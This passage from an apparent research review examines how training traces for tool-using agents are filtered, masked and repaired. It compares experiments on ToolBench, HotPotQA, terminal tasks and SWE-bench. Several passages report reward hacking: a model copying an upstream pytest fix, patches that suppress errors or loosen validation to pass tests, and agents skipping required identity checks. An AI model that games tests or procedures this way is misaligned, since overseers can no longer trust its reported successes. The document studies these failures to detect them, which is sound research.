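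These counts probably overstate the method's benefit, because they leave out false positives to which Gemini had given full marks on the rubric. The human labels show a smaller change. With four attempts per problem from each model, the rubric reward increased the number of right answers with sound reasoning from 251 to 304, but the number of false positives barely changed (152 and 153). False positives fell from 38% to 33% of right answers because there were more right answers overall. The method also seems to have replaced serious flaws with milder ones.

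Larger models also produced false positives on 32 problems that the researchers chose because the small model's reasoning was flawed every time it got them right. Human graders found flawed reasoning in 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Because of this selection, the rates don't apply to mathematics in general. Graders also had trouble following o4-mini's reasoning because it wrote so briefly, which may have inflated its rate.

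### Errors in tool-use training data

Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Matters*, found many faulty tool calls in two widely used datasets, ToolBench (the dataset from *ToolLLM*) and the smaller ToolAlpaca. They had ChatGPT grade about 125,000 examples from ToolBench and 4,200 from ToolAlpaca on six criteria. Three concern the user's request, which should be specific, coherent and solvable with the tools provided, and the other three concern the calls.

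| Share of examples with this flaw | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A parameter value is missing, wrong or invented | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| The calls don't cover the whole request | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Some calls are unnecessary | 45.1% | 15.9% |
| Any flaw in the calls | 74.4% | 35.5% |
| Any flaw in the calls or the request | 84.0% | 44.8% |

In one example, a user asks for the weather in "a specific location" without naming it, and the tool call gives the location as San Francisco. A grounding check would catch this error.

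The datasets have no known right answers, so these are not rates of right answers with wrong steps. An unnecessary call also makes a trace wasteful without making it wrong. The parameter errors are more worrying, and people found them too when Iskander and colleagues annotated 50 examples from each dataset to test ChatGPT's grading. The accuracy, precision and recall they report imply that they found parameter errors in 24 of the 50 ToolBench examples and 25 of the 50 from ToolAlpaca. With samples this small, the true rates could easily be 14 percentage points higher or lower.

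A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fulfilled 35% of test requests after training on 10,000 random ToolBench examples, and 45% after training on the original 73,000. With 10,000 examples that met all six criteria, it fulfilled 52%. With 10,000 examples selected only for good requests, it fulfilled 49%, so most of the gain over random examples came from removing bad requests. Also checking the calls added 3 points, which is within the margin of error.

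Developers who inspect their own data by hand report far fewer problems. *When2Call* (2025), a dataset about when a model should call a tool, reports that 94% of 150 generated answers and 82% of 100 generated questions were acceptable. A hand inspection of *APIGen*'s data had similarly favourable results. Lower error rates are plausible because both pipelines had been refined to avoid such errors and their tasks are mostly short, but the inspectors may also have been lenient in grading their own work.

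One dataset, *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), has human labels for the individual steps of tool-use traces. Annotators followed a model through 485 tasks that require several tools, such as a search engine, a calculator and a stock price lookup, and marked 1,731 steps as correct or incorrect. They rewrote each incorrect step, and the model continued from the corrected version. This gives reliable labels and a sound path to every answer, but nobody can tell where the uncorrected mistakes would have led. If an annotator changes 181 to 118, for example, the trace can no longer reach a right answer despite the wrong number. The labels therefore can't be used to calculate the share of right answers that hide a wrong step.

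They can test judge models, however. Nath and colleagues asked 16 models to pick the better of two steps, the original faulty one and its corrected version. With ties counted as half a point, the models averaged 67.5%, while guessing would give 50%. The best, o1-preview, scored 80.2%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges should do better.

### Patches that pass and rules that break

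In programming tasks, a wrong patch (a change to the code) can pass if the tests overlook some required behaviour. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, describes an audit for such cases. A coding agent attempts each task four times. A second agent receives the patches, the test results and the full logs, lists the requirements for a correct solution, and judges each patch against them. The tests may be too weak if this agent rejects a patch that passed, or too strict if it accepts one that failed. Xiaomi uses these disagreements to find tasks that need repair, but doesn't calculate a rate of wrong patches from them.

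Separate audits examined patches from the viewpoint of someone who has to maintain the code. They found that as models were trained on test results without a further quality grader, their patches increasingly suppressed errors, loosened validation or changed settings specific to the evaluation. Such patches can pass more tests while making real faults harder to notice.

An outcome check can accept the wrong result. In one security task, the model has to find an input that triggers a particular bug, but large C and C++ programs often have dozens of other ways to crash, so a check for any crash could accept an input that triggers a different bug. Xiaomi accepts an input only if the crash has the right type and happens in the right place.

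Sometimes the patch itself is correct, but the model got it in the wrong way. Many programming tasks come from public projects whose developers fixed the bug long ago. In one of Xiaomi's examples, a model working on pytest, a testing tool, installed a newer version of pytest and read the fix in its source code. The copied fix works, so no test of the patch could reveal the copying, and someone has to read the log to find it.

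Xiaomi removed later versions of the code from the environments, cleared stored files and blocked network access. It then had a "hack agent" search for remaining loopholes, closed them and repeated the search until the agent could no longer exploit any of the environments. The agent found many loopholes that the developers had not seen during training. The report charts the share of environments the agent could exploit over successive rounds.

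In the final training runs, confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% of attempts. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a 2% rate would mean about 500 hacks per step. The figure includes only hacks that the grader could confirm, and it was measured after a thorough cleanup, in a run that gave confirmed hacks no reward. It is good evidence that these measures work, but not that hacking is rare in traces from developers who don't take them.

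*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines customer service agents on τ-bench and uses the term "corrupt success" for cases where an agent completes the task but violates the proper procedure. It evaluates whether the agent achieved the goal, how efficiently it worked, how well it served and informed the user, and whether it followed company policy and based its statements on data it had seen. In tests on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and a Mistral model, the last measure was independent of the other three, so a high success rate is a poor guide to whether an agent follows the rules.

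Prabhakar and colleagues built the tasks for their training data on τ-bench. Their check compares database states, so it would pass a correct refund even if the assistant had skipped a required identity check.

### How far the graders can be trusted

Most of the large audits depend on a judge model, and three of the papers compared the judge's labels with human ones. In the table, a "flag" is a case the judge marked as flawed.

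| Judge | Material | Flawed cases missed | Flags that were wrong | Flags per 100 flawed cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B (Ding and colleagues) | mathematics | 9% | 15% | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mang and colleagues) | mathematics | 3% | 24% | 128 |
| ChatGPT (Iskander and colleagues) | ToolBench calls | 6% | 17% | 113 |
| ChatGPT (Iskander and colleagues) | ToolAlpaca calls | 15% | 30% | 121 |

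All of these judges flagged more cases than were flawed, so rates based on them are probably somewhat too high. Gemini, for example, rejected 46% of the right answers from the model without rubric training, while the annotators rejected 38%. Of the 388 solutions Gemini rejected, 93 were sound. Mang and colleagues credit it with a precision of 98.1% and very few spurious accusations, but that precision is the share of accepted solutions that were sound, so it doesn't measure how often Gemini rejected sound ones.

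The audits also differ in what they count as a flaw. If a model looks up order 181, notices the slip, looks up 118 and correctly answers yes, the answer doesn't rely on the wrong lookup. The trace is therefore not a false positive as defined at the start, but it is one under the definition in *FAPO*, which counts any invalid step. Iskander and colleagues would count the first lookup as unnecessary, and Mang and colleagues include slips that don't affect the answer. Xiaomi's 2% covers only attempts that gamed the check, so it would include neither this trace nor trace B.

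Repaired mistakes are probably more common in tool use than in mathematics because a tool's reply often reveals that something went wrong. Nath and colleagues trained a reward model to score each step and used it to pick the best of 30 traces. Ranking traces by their highest-scoring step found a right answer for 60.3% of tasks, while ranking them by their lowest-scoring step found one for 23.7%. They attribute the lower figure partly to good traces that contain a wrong step and then recover. An audit that counts every wrong step would overstate the problem in such data, and a filter that rejects every trace with a wrong step would discard many useful ones.

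### From mathematics to tool use

Many of the flaws counted in the mathematics audits have no close parallel in tool use. Neglected preconditions, overgeneralization and unverified assumptions make up 73 of the 131 classified cases, and in most of them the model asserts something true without proving it. That is a serious fault in a proof but often harmless in a trace about an order. Only a third of the cases are numerical coincidences or miracle steps, the types closest to trace B and to an answer that ignores the tools. If the same share held among the 38% that the annotators rejected, about 12% of the total would have flaws of these types.

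Other differences suggest that right answers hide wrong steps more often in tool use than in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues expected mathematics to be unusually favourable, because a wrong step there usually leads to a wrong answer. In other domains bad behaviour can improve the measured result, for example if an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. Skipping an identity check makes a refund easier to complete, and copying a published fix makes a patch more likely to pass. Many tool tasks also have answers that are easy to guess, and the results on GPQA-Diamond suggest that this alone can make half of the right answers unreliable.

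The rates from mathematics are therefore a reason to expect false positives in filtered tool-use traces, but they can't be used to estimate how many there are. That would require taking a random sample of traces that passed a final-answer filter and checking every call and conclusion against what the tools returned, which none of these audits did.

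## Experiments that compare ways of choosing whole traces

Researchers can measure how a filter affects the student model without knowing how many false positives the dataset contains. They train copies of one model on differently selected traces and compare how well the copies perform. The results for tool use seem to contradict each other. Keeping only the traces with correct results helped in one experiment, did harm in others and made little difference to accuracy in another.

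Part of the trouble is that a final-answer filter removes hard tasks along with wrong traces, because the teacher usually fails at hard tasks. Suppose a shop has 10,000 traces, half for simple questions like the one about order 118 and half for a harder job, such as refunding every item that arrived late last month. If the teacher succeeds at 90% of the simple questions and 10% of the hard jobs, the filter keeps 4,500 simple traces and 500 hard ones. If the shop ran more attempts until it had 10,000 passing traces, about 9,000 of them would still be for simple questions. A student trained on that set might do worse at refunds even if every trace were flawless.

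### Four filters on search traces

Goldie and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 attempt 10,000 questions five times each, using a search engine. They took the questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and left out those labelled easy. They selected training data from the 50,000 traces in four ways: with no filter, a step filter, a final-answer filter, and both filters. Each training set had the same number of traces.

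Their main training method, SWiRL, is a form of reinforcement learning that works on single steps. It cuts a trace with $K$ actions into $K$ exercises, one for each state $s_i$. The student reads the state and writes its own next action, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scores that action. Training maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\; a \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[R(a \mid s)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of states in the selected traces and $R$ is Gemini's score. No searches run during training, because the states already contain the search results.

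Training on any of the four selections made the model more accurate, and the step filter alone consistently gave the highest accuracy. On every benchmark except MuSiQue, whose questions chain several simpler ones together, keeping only traces with right answers, with or without the step filter, gave lower accuracy than using unfiltered traces.

Goldie and colleagues suggest that the method benefits from seeing both good and bad examples. The formula suggests a simpler explanation. The student reads the actions in a trace only as context for its own next action and isn't trained to copy them, so it can't learn to imitate a wrong final answer. A failed trace in which a sensible search returned nothing useful is a good training example, and a final-answer filter would discard it with no benefit to the student.

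The ranking changed with supervised fine-tuning, which does train the student to copy the actions. The student did better when trained on traces that had passed both filters than on traces that had passed only the step filter. But fine-tuning also left the model worse than it was before any training. Goldie and colleagues attribute this to a tendency of fine-tuned models to memorize instead of generalize.

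Gemma also had little to gain from the traces, because it had written them itself. A model that learns perfectly from its own unfiltered traces ends up exactly where it started, so any improvement has to come from the filter, and overfitting can make the model worse. Fine-tuning Gemma on traces from a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, lowered its accuracy further, possibly because Gemini's traces are too unlike what Gemma would write.

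### Terminal tasks with and without the failures

Fine-tuning on failed traces looks much better with terminal tasks. Pi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on three selections of traces that the teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced for their generated tasks. Before this fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B solved only 2.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Traces kept | Number | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
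| All | 264,207 | 12.4% ± 2.3 |
| Only those the teacher completed | 104,603 | 6.7% ± 2.2 |
| Only those that passed the tests | 83,448 | 5.1% ± 2.1 |

Pi and colleagues offer two explanations: strict filtering discards more than half of the data, and failed traces show the student realistic errors and how to recover from them. The experiment can't separate the two because the selections differ so much in size. The amount of training also differs, since each run went through its data twice in batches of 128, or about 4,100 updates for the full set and 1,300 for the passing traces.

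Most of the fall in score from 12.4% to 5.1% came from removing the unfinished traces. The set of passing traces is only a fifth smaller than the set of completed ones, so comparing those two is a closer test of the correctness check itself. The score was 1.7 points lower with the passing traces, which is within the margin of error. The overall fall is therefore weaker evidence against filtering for correctness than it seems.

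Another result in the same paper shows that size can't be the whole explanation. The full set has 139,841 traces for tasks built from lists of skills and 124,366 for tasks adapted from existing problems. Training on the skill-based traces alone gave 12.4%, the same as the full set, while training on the adapted ones alone gave 6.2%. Removing the adapted traces, nearly half of the data, therefore didn't lower the score. If the filters happened to remove mostly skill-based traces, that would lower the scores whether or not failed traces are useful training data.

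A milder filter had little effect. Pi and colleagues had no tests for their prompts from mathematics, programming and software repair, so they could only drop the unfinished traces. This removed 13% of the data, and the score was 8.1%, compared with 9.7% for the full set. On the mathematics prompts alone, the score was higher with the filtered set, at 7.2% compared with 5.4%. All these differences are within the noise.

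In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared training sets of equal size. They built 5,723 terminal tasks from "agent skills", which are packaged instructions that people had written and shared online. They then collected one trace per task from DeepSeek-V3.2, and about 2,300 of the traces passed their tests. The table shows how student models with 8 and 14 billion parameters scored on single attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.0.

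| Training data | Traces | 8B student | 14B student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All traces | 5,700 | 15.7% | 21.3% |
| Reduced set | 2,300 | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| Passing traces only | 2,300 | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| All traces, failures penalized | 5,700 | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| All traces for tasks that chain skills from different areas | 1,000 | 10.1% | 15.7% |

Removing the failed traces lowered scores more than shrinking the dataset to the same size, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that failed traces play a critical role. However, the benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the 2.3-point gap between the reduced set and the passing traces amounts to two tasks. With three attempts per task, the gap was three tasks for the smaller student and two for the larger. The reduced set gave better results every time, but both students were trained on the same two sets, so an unlucky selection of 2,300 traces would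 have affected both.

Sets of equal size can also differ in difficulty. When each task has only one trace, dropping a failed trace also drops its task. In the last row of the table, 1,000 traces, including failures, were as useful as 2,300 passing traces, apparently because their tasks were more demanding or more varied. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that failed traces cover harder tasks, and say they also contain richer examples of correcting mistakes. Their comparison can't show how much each of these contributes.

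They penalized failed traces by reversing the sign of the loss on them, so that training made every token in those traces less likely. This gave the worst result with the full data. They attribute this to the many correct steps in a failed trace, which the penalty suppresses along with the wrong ones. That is plausible, but a reversed loss can damage a model whatever text it is applied to, because it keeps rewarding the model for pushing probabilities closer to zero.

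### What a failed trace can teach

Some failed traces may be correct, because a generated test can reject a correct solution, for example by expecting a different date format from the one the task specifies. Cheng and colleagues checked that each test ran and that it failed before the teacher had done anything, but neither check would reveal that a test rejects correct solutions.

Other failed traces are mostly correct. If the teacher refunds nineteen late items and misses the twentieth, the shop's test fails the whole trace. Supervised fine-tuning on that trace would still teach the student to find orders, read delivery dates and issue refunds. The final-answer filter would keep trace B, even though one of its two steps is wrong.

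This probably explains part of the difference between the search and terminal experiments. The search traces have at most five steps, including the answer, so at least a fifth of the steps in a failed trace are bad. The traces in *Terminal-World* average about 13 steps, so if a single mistake causes a failure, more than nine-tenths of the steps are still worth copying. But many failures must contain more than one mistake, and an initial misreading of the task could make a dozen of the teacher's steps useless.

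The students also had different amounts to learn. Gemma already answered about two-thirds of the HotPotQA questions before training. Qwen3-8B could do almost nothing in the terminal, where the software connecting it to the tools requires each reply to contain an analysis, a plan and a list of commands in a fixed format. Failed traces teach this format as well as successful ones do, along with the habit of running a command and reading its output. Failed traces would presumably become less useful once a student has learned these basics, but none of these experiments continues training long enough to test this.

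### Longer traces and weaker teachers

Raoof and colleagues compared simpler rules for dropping traces, none of which checked correctness. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 traces for each rule and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, OpenThoughts-TBLite and 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified. OpenThoughts-TBLite has 100 terminal tasks with a wider spread of difficulty. In the SWE-Bench Verified tasks, the model has to fix bugs in real software.

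| Traces dropped | SWE-Bench Verified | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those with fewer than five turns | 29.0% | 19.1% | 11.6% |
| Those that ran out of time | 26.7% | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Those from subagents (helper agents) | 23.0% | 17.3% | 10.9% |

Dropping short traces worked best on all three benchmarks. Since long traces contain more text to learn from, Raoof and colleagues also compared two sets with the same number of tokens, about 145 million each. One contained 9,859 traces with at least five turns, and the other contained 14,470 traces chosen at random. Training on the longer traces still gave higher scores, 24.7% against 19.3% on SWE-Bench Verified and 10.9% against 7.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On TBLite the difference was within the noise.

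The two experiments also show roughly how much such results vary. With the rule that drops short traces, the trained model scored 29.0% on SWE-Bench Verified using 10,000 traces and 24.7% using 9,859, a difference almost as large as the rule's advantage over random selection. The standard errors, about 1.6 points on this benchmark, come from repeating the test on an already trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs.

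A minimum trace length also changes the mix of tasks in the data, but in the opposite direction to a final-answer filter. A task that the teacher finishes in three turns is probably easy, so dropping short traces leaves a harder mix. In a separate experiment, Raoof and colleagues used the length of GPT-5's responses to tasks as a sign of difficulty and chose tasks by it. Students trained on the tasks with the longest responses averaged 17.4% across the three benchmarks, compared with 14.1% for tasks chosen at random, which supports the idea that hard tasks are valuable. But the tasks with the shortest responses also beat the random ones, averaging 16.0%, so either difficulty is only part of the explanation or results vary more from run to run than they appear to.

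Choosing a teacher is another way of choosing whole traces. Raoof and colleagues had five models produce traces from the same mix of task descriptions and trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each model's traces.

| Teacher | SWE-Bench Verified | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7 | 28.0% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3% | 14.2% | 8.2% |
| GLM-5 | 33.0% | 14.3% | 7.5% |
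| GLM-4.6 | 26.0% | 17.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% |

GPT-5.3-Codex itself scored highest of the five teachers on these benchmarks, but its student came last on all three. It is less clear which teacher is best. Raoof and colleagues rank GLM-4.7 first after adjusting for how widely scores vary on each benchmark, but the top three teachers are within half a point of each other in a plain average.

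Filtering by final answer would not have revealed this problem, because the strongest model presumably produces the most passing traces. GPT-5.3-Codex's traces are hard to learn from because of their steps or how the model writes them. It may solve tasks so directly that its traces show little of the exploring and checking that a weaker model needs. Developers of closed models also often withhold the full reasoning, in which case the student would be trained on commands without most of the reasoning behind them. Or the style may be too far from the student's own, as Goldie and colleagues suspected when training on Gemini's traces made Gemma worse. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a better performer isn't always a better teacher.

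### Letting the teacher take over

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) examines filtering in a different kind of data. A student first learns from complete teacher traces. It then attempts the training tasks itself, and the teacher takes over at a random point in an attempt. The student's steps remain in the context but have a loss mask of 0, so the student trains only on the teacher's continuation. It can therefore learn what to do in situations created by its own mistakes, which a competent teacher working alone would rarely encounter.

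The three main versions differ in when the teacher is called and what happens to its work:

| Version | Teacher continues | For how long | Continuations kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OP-Short | any student attempt | a few steps | all |
| OP-Success | any student attempt | to the end | those with a right result |
| OP-Critical | only attempts that failed | to the end | those with a right result |

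On HotPotQA, OP-Critical reached about the same accuracy as OP-Success with 30% lower teacher costs and 36% fewer training tokens. Another comparison, on HotPotQA and ALFWorld (a text game about household chores), kept only the first three to five steps of each continuation. OP-Critical reached about the same accuracy there as unfiltered continuations, with 27% to 42% lower teacher costs and roughly half the training tokens.

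It would be a mistake to credit the final-answer check with the lower teacher costs. By the time a continuation turns out to be wrong, the teacher has already written it. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* therefore counts every call to the teacher, including those whose output is thrown away:

$$C = p_{\text{in}}\,(N_{\text{in}} - N_{\text{cache}}) + p_{\text{cache}}\,N_{\text{cache}} + p_{\text{out}}\,N_{\text{out}}$$

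Here $N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens the teacher reads and writes, $N_{\text{cache}}$ is the number of input tokens the provider has stored from the previous call, and each $p$ is a price per token. Discarding a finished continuation leaves $C$ unchanged. OP-Critical lowers $C$ by not calling the teacher on tasks the student has already solved.

That rule also affects the mix of tasks. Requiring the student to have failed favours hard tasks, while requiring the teacher to succeed favours easy ones, so the two effects partly cancel out. The rule therefore removes wrong endings without filling the data with tasks the student can already do, which may explain why OP-Critical could do without half the training tokens while the passing traces of Pi and colleagues did so badly.

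OP-Short, the version that doesn't check answers, also did well, beating the best student trained only on complete teacher traces at 20% lower teacher cost on HotPotQA and 83% lower on a set of terminal tasks. A continuation of a few steps usually stops before there is an answer to check. If most of the teacher's next steps are good, as one would hope from a capable teacher, the student can learn from them even if no one knows how the task would have ended.

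### Same number of traces, different tasks

Most of these comparisons control the amount of data in some way, but hardly any control the tasks.

| Comparison | Same amount of data? | Same mix of tasks? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goldie and colleagues, four filters | yes, in traces | no |
| Pi and colleagues, terminal traces | no | no |
| Cheng and colleagues, passing traces against a reduced set | yes, in traces | no |
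| Raoof and colleagues, short traces dropped | yes, in tokens | no |
| Raoof and colleagues, five teachers | yes, in traces | yes |
| *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, OP-Critical against no filter | no | no |

Goldie and colleagues drew every selection from the same 10,000 questions, but a question that Gemma answered correctly all five times could supply five traces to the filtered set, and one it always got wrong could supply none. Only the comparison between teachers keeps the tasks the same, and it doesn't involve a filter.

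Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty. They could take only the tasks for which a teacher has produced both a passing and a failed trace, then train one student on the passing traces and another on the failed ones. The two sets would contain the same tasks in the same proportions, and researchers could trim them to equal length. The data from Goldie and colleagues, which has five traces per question, would already allow this. The result would apply only to tasks of medium difficulty, since a teacher that always succeeds or always fails at a task can't supply both kinds of trace.

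Losing every trace for a task is probably more harmful than losing some of them. When Raoof and colleagues increased a dataset from 31,600 to 100,000 traces by having the teacher repeat the same tasks, their 32-billion-parameter student hardly improved. When they added rewritten versions of some tasks instead, it kept improving on all three benchmarks. So a filter may do little damage by removing four of a task's five traces, but a lot by removing the only trace for a hard task. This risk is greatest for pipelines that collect one trace per task, like that of Cheng and colleagues.

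None of the terminal experiments isolates the effect of false positives, which are traces with a right result and a wrong step, because their filters remove only failures. Goldie and colleagues come closest by comparing the final-answer filter alone with both filters together, since adding the step filter removes the suspected false positives. In reinforcement learning, even this cleaner set did worse than unfiltered traces on most benchmarks, so the cleaning did not make up for the situations lost with the wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning is the more relevant case because the student would copy the wrong steps, but there the reported advantage of using both filters is over the step filter alone. That result shows the value of adding the answer filter, but not whether adding the step filter to it helps.

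### Whether the students' steps became sounder

All of these experiments rank the selections by how often the student completes a task, which can't show whether the student's steps became sounder. A student that learned never to compare order numbers would still answer many of the shop's yes-or-no questions correctly. On a benchmark made of such questions, it could score higher than a more careful student that makes arithmetic mistakes.

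Cheng and colleagues compared their 32-billion-parameter student with the model of the same size from Pi and colleagues on tasks that both solved. A smaller share of their student's commands failed, and it needed only 10.2 steps on average. These results suggest efficiency, but a command that runs can still be the wrong one. The comparison is also between two complete datasets, so it doesn't show the effect of keeping or dropping failures.

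Goldie and colleagues took 500 traces for 100 questions from each of two benchmarks and used a judge model to grade each step as reasonable or unreasonable. They averaged the grades within each trace and then across traces.

| Questions | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HotPotQA | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 91.6% |

On HotPotQA, the share of steps that the judge rejected fell by about half. The model also improved on GSM8K's school mathematics, where it used a calculator. Since it had trained only on search questions, this suggests that it learned something more general than how to search.

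Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, with the same prompt it had used to filter steps. It had also scored the student's actions throughout training, so the student could have learned to take steps that Gemini accepts, even if they are not sound. If Gemini tends to overlook a wrong order number, the filter would keep traces with that mistake, the reward would not discourage it, and the final grading would miss it.

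The students' answers provide some evidence of improvement that doesn't depend on Gemini's scores. On 1,500 HotPotQA questions, the share of right answers rose from 66.7% to 74.7%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The untrained Gemma 2 graded the answers against the known ones, and a manual check of 100 gradings found few errors. So the improvement was not just higher scores from Gemini, but the rise in right answers can't confirm that the steps behind them improved as much as those scores suggest.

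The step scores don't compare the filters either, since they cover only the model before and after training. To find out which selection leads to sounder steps, researchers would have to grade traces from students trained on each of the four. Preferably, the graders would be humans, or a judge that played no part in the training, and would not know which student wrote which trace.

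## Experiments that mask, repair or grade single steps

Dropping trace C removes a correct lookup from the student's training data, and keeping trace B trains the student on a wrong one. Instead of keeping or dropping whole traces, developers can leave a wrong step out of the loss, have a model rewrite it, or score every step and use the scores to decide what to train on. All three methods require telling good steps from bad ones, and most of the disappointing results below arise because models do this unreliably.

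### Masking wrong steps in failed traces

Slinko and colleagues tested masking on 5,000 passing and 5,000 failed programming traces from SWE-smith. For each failed trace, a critic model, Claude 4 Sonnet, worked out an ideal shortest path to the solution, then labelled every step as good, unnecessary or harmful. Its input didn't include whether the trace had passed. The researchers masked only the harmful steps ($w_i = 0$).

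In trace C, the lookup of order 118 is right and the total of £460 is wrong. Suppose the student gives the token 118 a probability of 0.95 and the token 460 a probability of 0.02. Counting only these two tokens, the loss is

$$-\log 0.95 - \log 0.02 \approx 3.96 \ \text{ without a mask}, \qquad -\log 0.95 \approx 0.05 \ \text{ with } w_2 = 0$$

Without the mask, almost all of the loss comes from the wrong sum. Slinko and colleagues considered cutting the trace off at the first mistake, or deleting the mistakes, instead of masking them. Cutting the trace off would lose any later correction, such as a third step that changes the total to £560, and deleting the mistakes would create a sequence of events that never happened.

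They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on several combinations and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Traces | Tasks solved | Solved at least once in 7 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 7.0% | |
| Failed | 5,000 | 28.5% | 42.3% |
| Failed, masked | 5,000 | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Passing and failed | 10,000 | 28.5% | 43.8% |
| Passing | 5,000 | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Passing, plus failed with masks | 10,000 | 32.2% | 45.8% |
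| Passing and failed, both masked | 10,000 | 29.4% | 41.2% |

Even unmasked failures taught the student most of what it learned. Adding masked failures to the passing traces raised the score by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.3. But the seven repeats behind the main figures appear to be seven tests of one trained model, and models trained identically except for the random seed differed by 1.1 points on average. The student also didn't solve any more tasks at least once. For failed traces alone, Slinko and colleagues trained several models, and masking helped by about 1.1 points. (Their blog post shows a gain of two points because it compares the masked average with the lowest of three unmasked runs.)

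The comparison omits the simpler alternative of adding more passing traces, which requires no critic. About 39% of SWE-smith's 25,000 traces passed, so nearly 5,000 more were available.

The critic was also inaccurate. On 444 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, 60% of the steps it flagged as harmful were harmful, and it found only 28% of the harmful ones. It flagged 7.1% of the steps in failed traces. If its error rates were the same there, about 15% of those steps were harmful, and the student still trained on most of the harmful ones. So a small gain with this critic does little to rule out a larger gain from masking with a better one.

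### Masking inside traces that passed

To avoid training a model on the wrong lookup in trace B, a developer has to mask steps in traces with right answers. When Slinko and colleagues extended their masks to the passing traces, the score fell from 32.2% to 29.4%, although the critic had flagged only 4.1% of the steps in those traces. The critic's prompt may have caused the drop, because it treats a move away from the imagined shortest path as harmful. In one successful run that they show, a step is labelled "mistake" because the model started fixing the code before reproducing the bug. Many of the masked steps may have been useful exploration. The drop is larger than the usual difference between seeds, but ruling out chance would take more training runs.

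Errors reported by software are a safer guide. *SWE-Lego* (2026) searches the terminal's output for error messages and masks the steps that caused them, except when the errors come from reproducing a bug or running tests, since those commands are often supposed to fail. This masking raised the student's score by over 2 points. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a narrower version, masking only the turns that triggered a formatting error in 6,548 passing traces. The model's score rose from about 11% to about 20%, but that includes the effect of the fine-tuning itself. Neither method would catch the mistake in trace B, which causes no error message.

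For traces from web searches, *Iris* (Ziyuan Liu, Hengqi Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model instead. It first drops traces with wrong answers, endless repetition or too few tool calls. The judge then criticizes a sample of the remaining traces in free form, and recurring faults become a written rubric. Using this rubric, the judge marks each turn KEEP or MASK. It is given the question, the reference answer and a few neighbouring turns, and checks for faults such as redundant searches, made-up tool names and reasoning that doesn't match the action taken.

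The recipe masks at most 10% of the turns in any trace. Slinko and colleagues' result suggests this caution is sensible, but the cap also leaves some errors in the loss. Trace B has only two turns, so neither could be masked. In a trace of 20 turns, the judge could mask two, but if the model looks up the wrong order in turn 3 and relies on it until the end, most of the affected turns stay in the loss. The smaller of the two *Iris* models scores 82.2% on BrowseComp, a hard test of web search, but there is no version trained without masking to compare it with, so we can't tell whether masking contributed.

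### Repairing a trace

Masking takes a bad step out of the lesson without putting a better one in its place. Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, have a model repair the trace, in a method called AutoTraj. They generated two traces for each of 10,000 questions, using a search engine and a code interpreter as tools. Of these 20,000 traces, 11,587 had wrong answers and went straight to repair. The other 8,413 got a quality score:

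$$S = 0.4\,S_{\text{conf}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{len}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{rep}}$$

$S_{\text{conf}}$ is 0 if the trace contains a word such as "maybe", "probably" or "recheck", and 1 otherwise. $S_{\text{len}}$ is highest for the shortest correct trace to the same question, and $S_{\text{rep}}$ falls as phrases repeat. A trace counts as good if it scores at least 0.86, and 5,938 traces did. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, rewrote the other 14,062. Of these, 7,178 then had a correct answer and a high enough score, which brought the training set to 13,116 traces.

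None of this checks whether a step is sound. Trace B would probably score close to 1 because it is short, confident and right. A trace that includes "let me recheck the order number" scores at most 0.6, so it goes to repair and can return only after the rewriter removes "recheck".

This bias can spread, because Gong and colleagues also use the pairs of original and repaired traces to train a reward model $r_\phi$. For a question $q$ with a poor trace $\tau^-$ and its repaired version $\tau^+$, the loss is

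$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(q, \tau^+) - r_\phi(q, \tau^-)\big)$$

which falls as the repaired trace's score rises above the original's. During reinforcement learning, right answers earn a bonus of 0.2 times this score if it is positive. With both stages, a 7-billion-parameter student averaged 34.4% on nine benchmarks. Tool-Star, an earlier method that fine-tunes on 54,000 traces, reached 32.0%.

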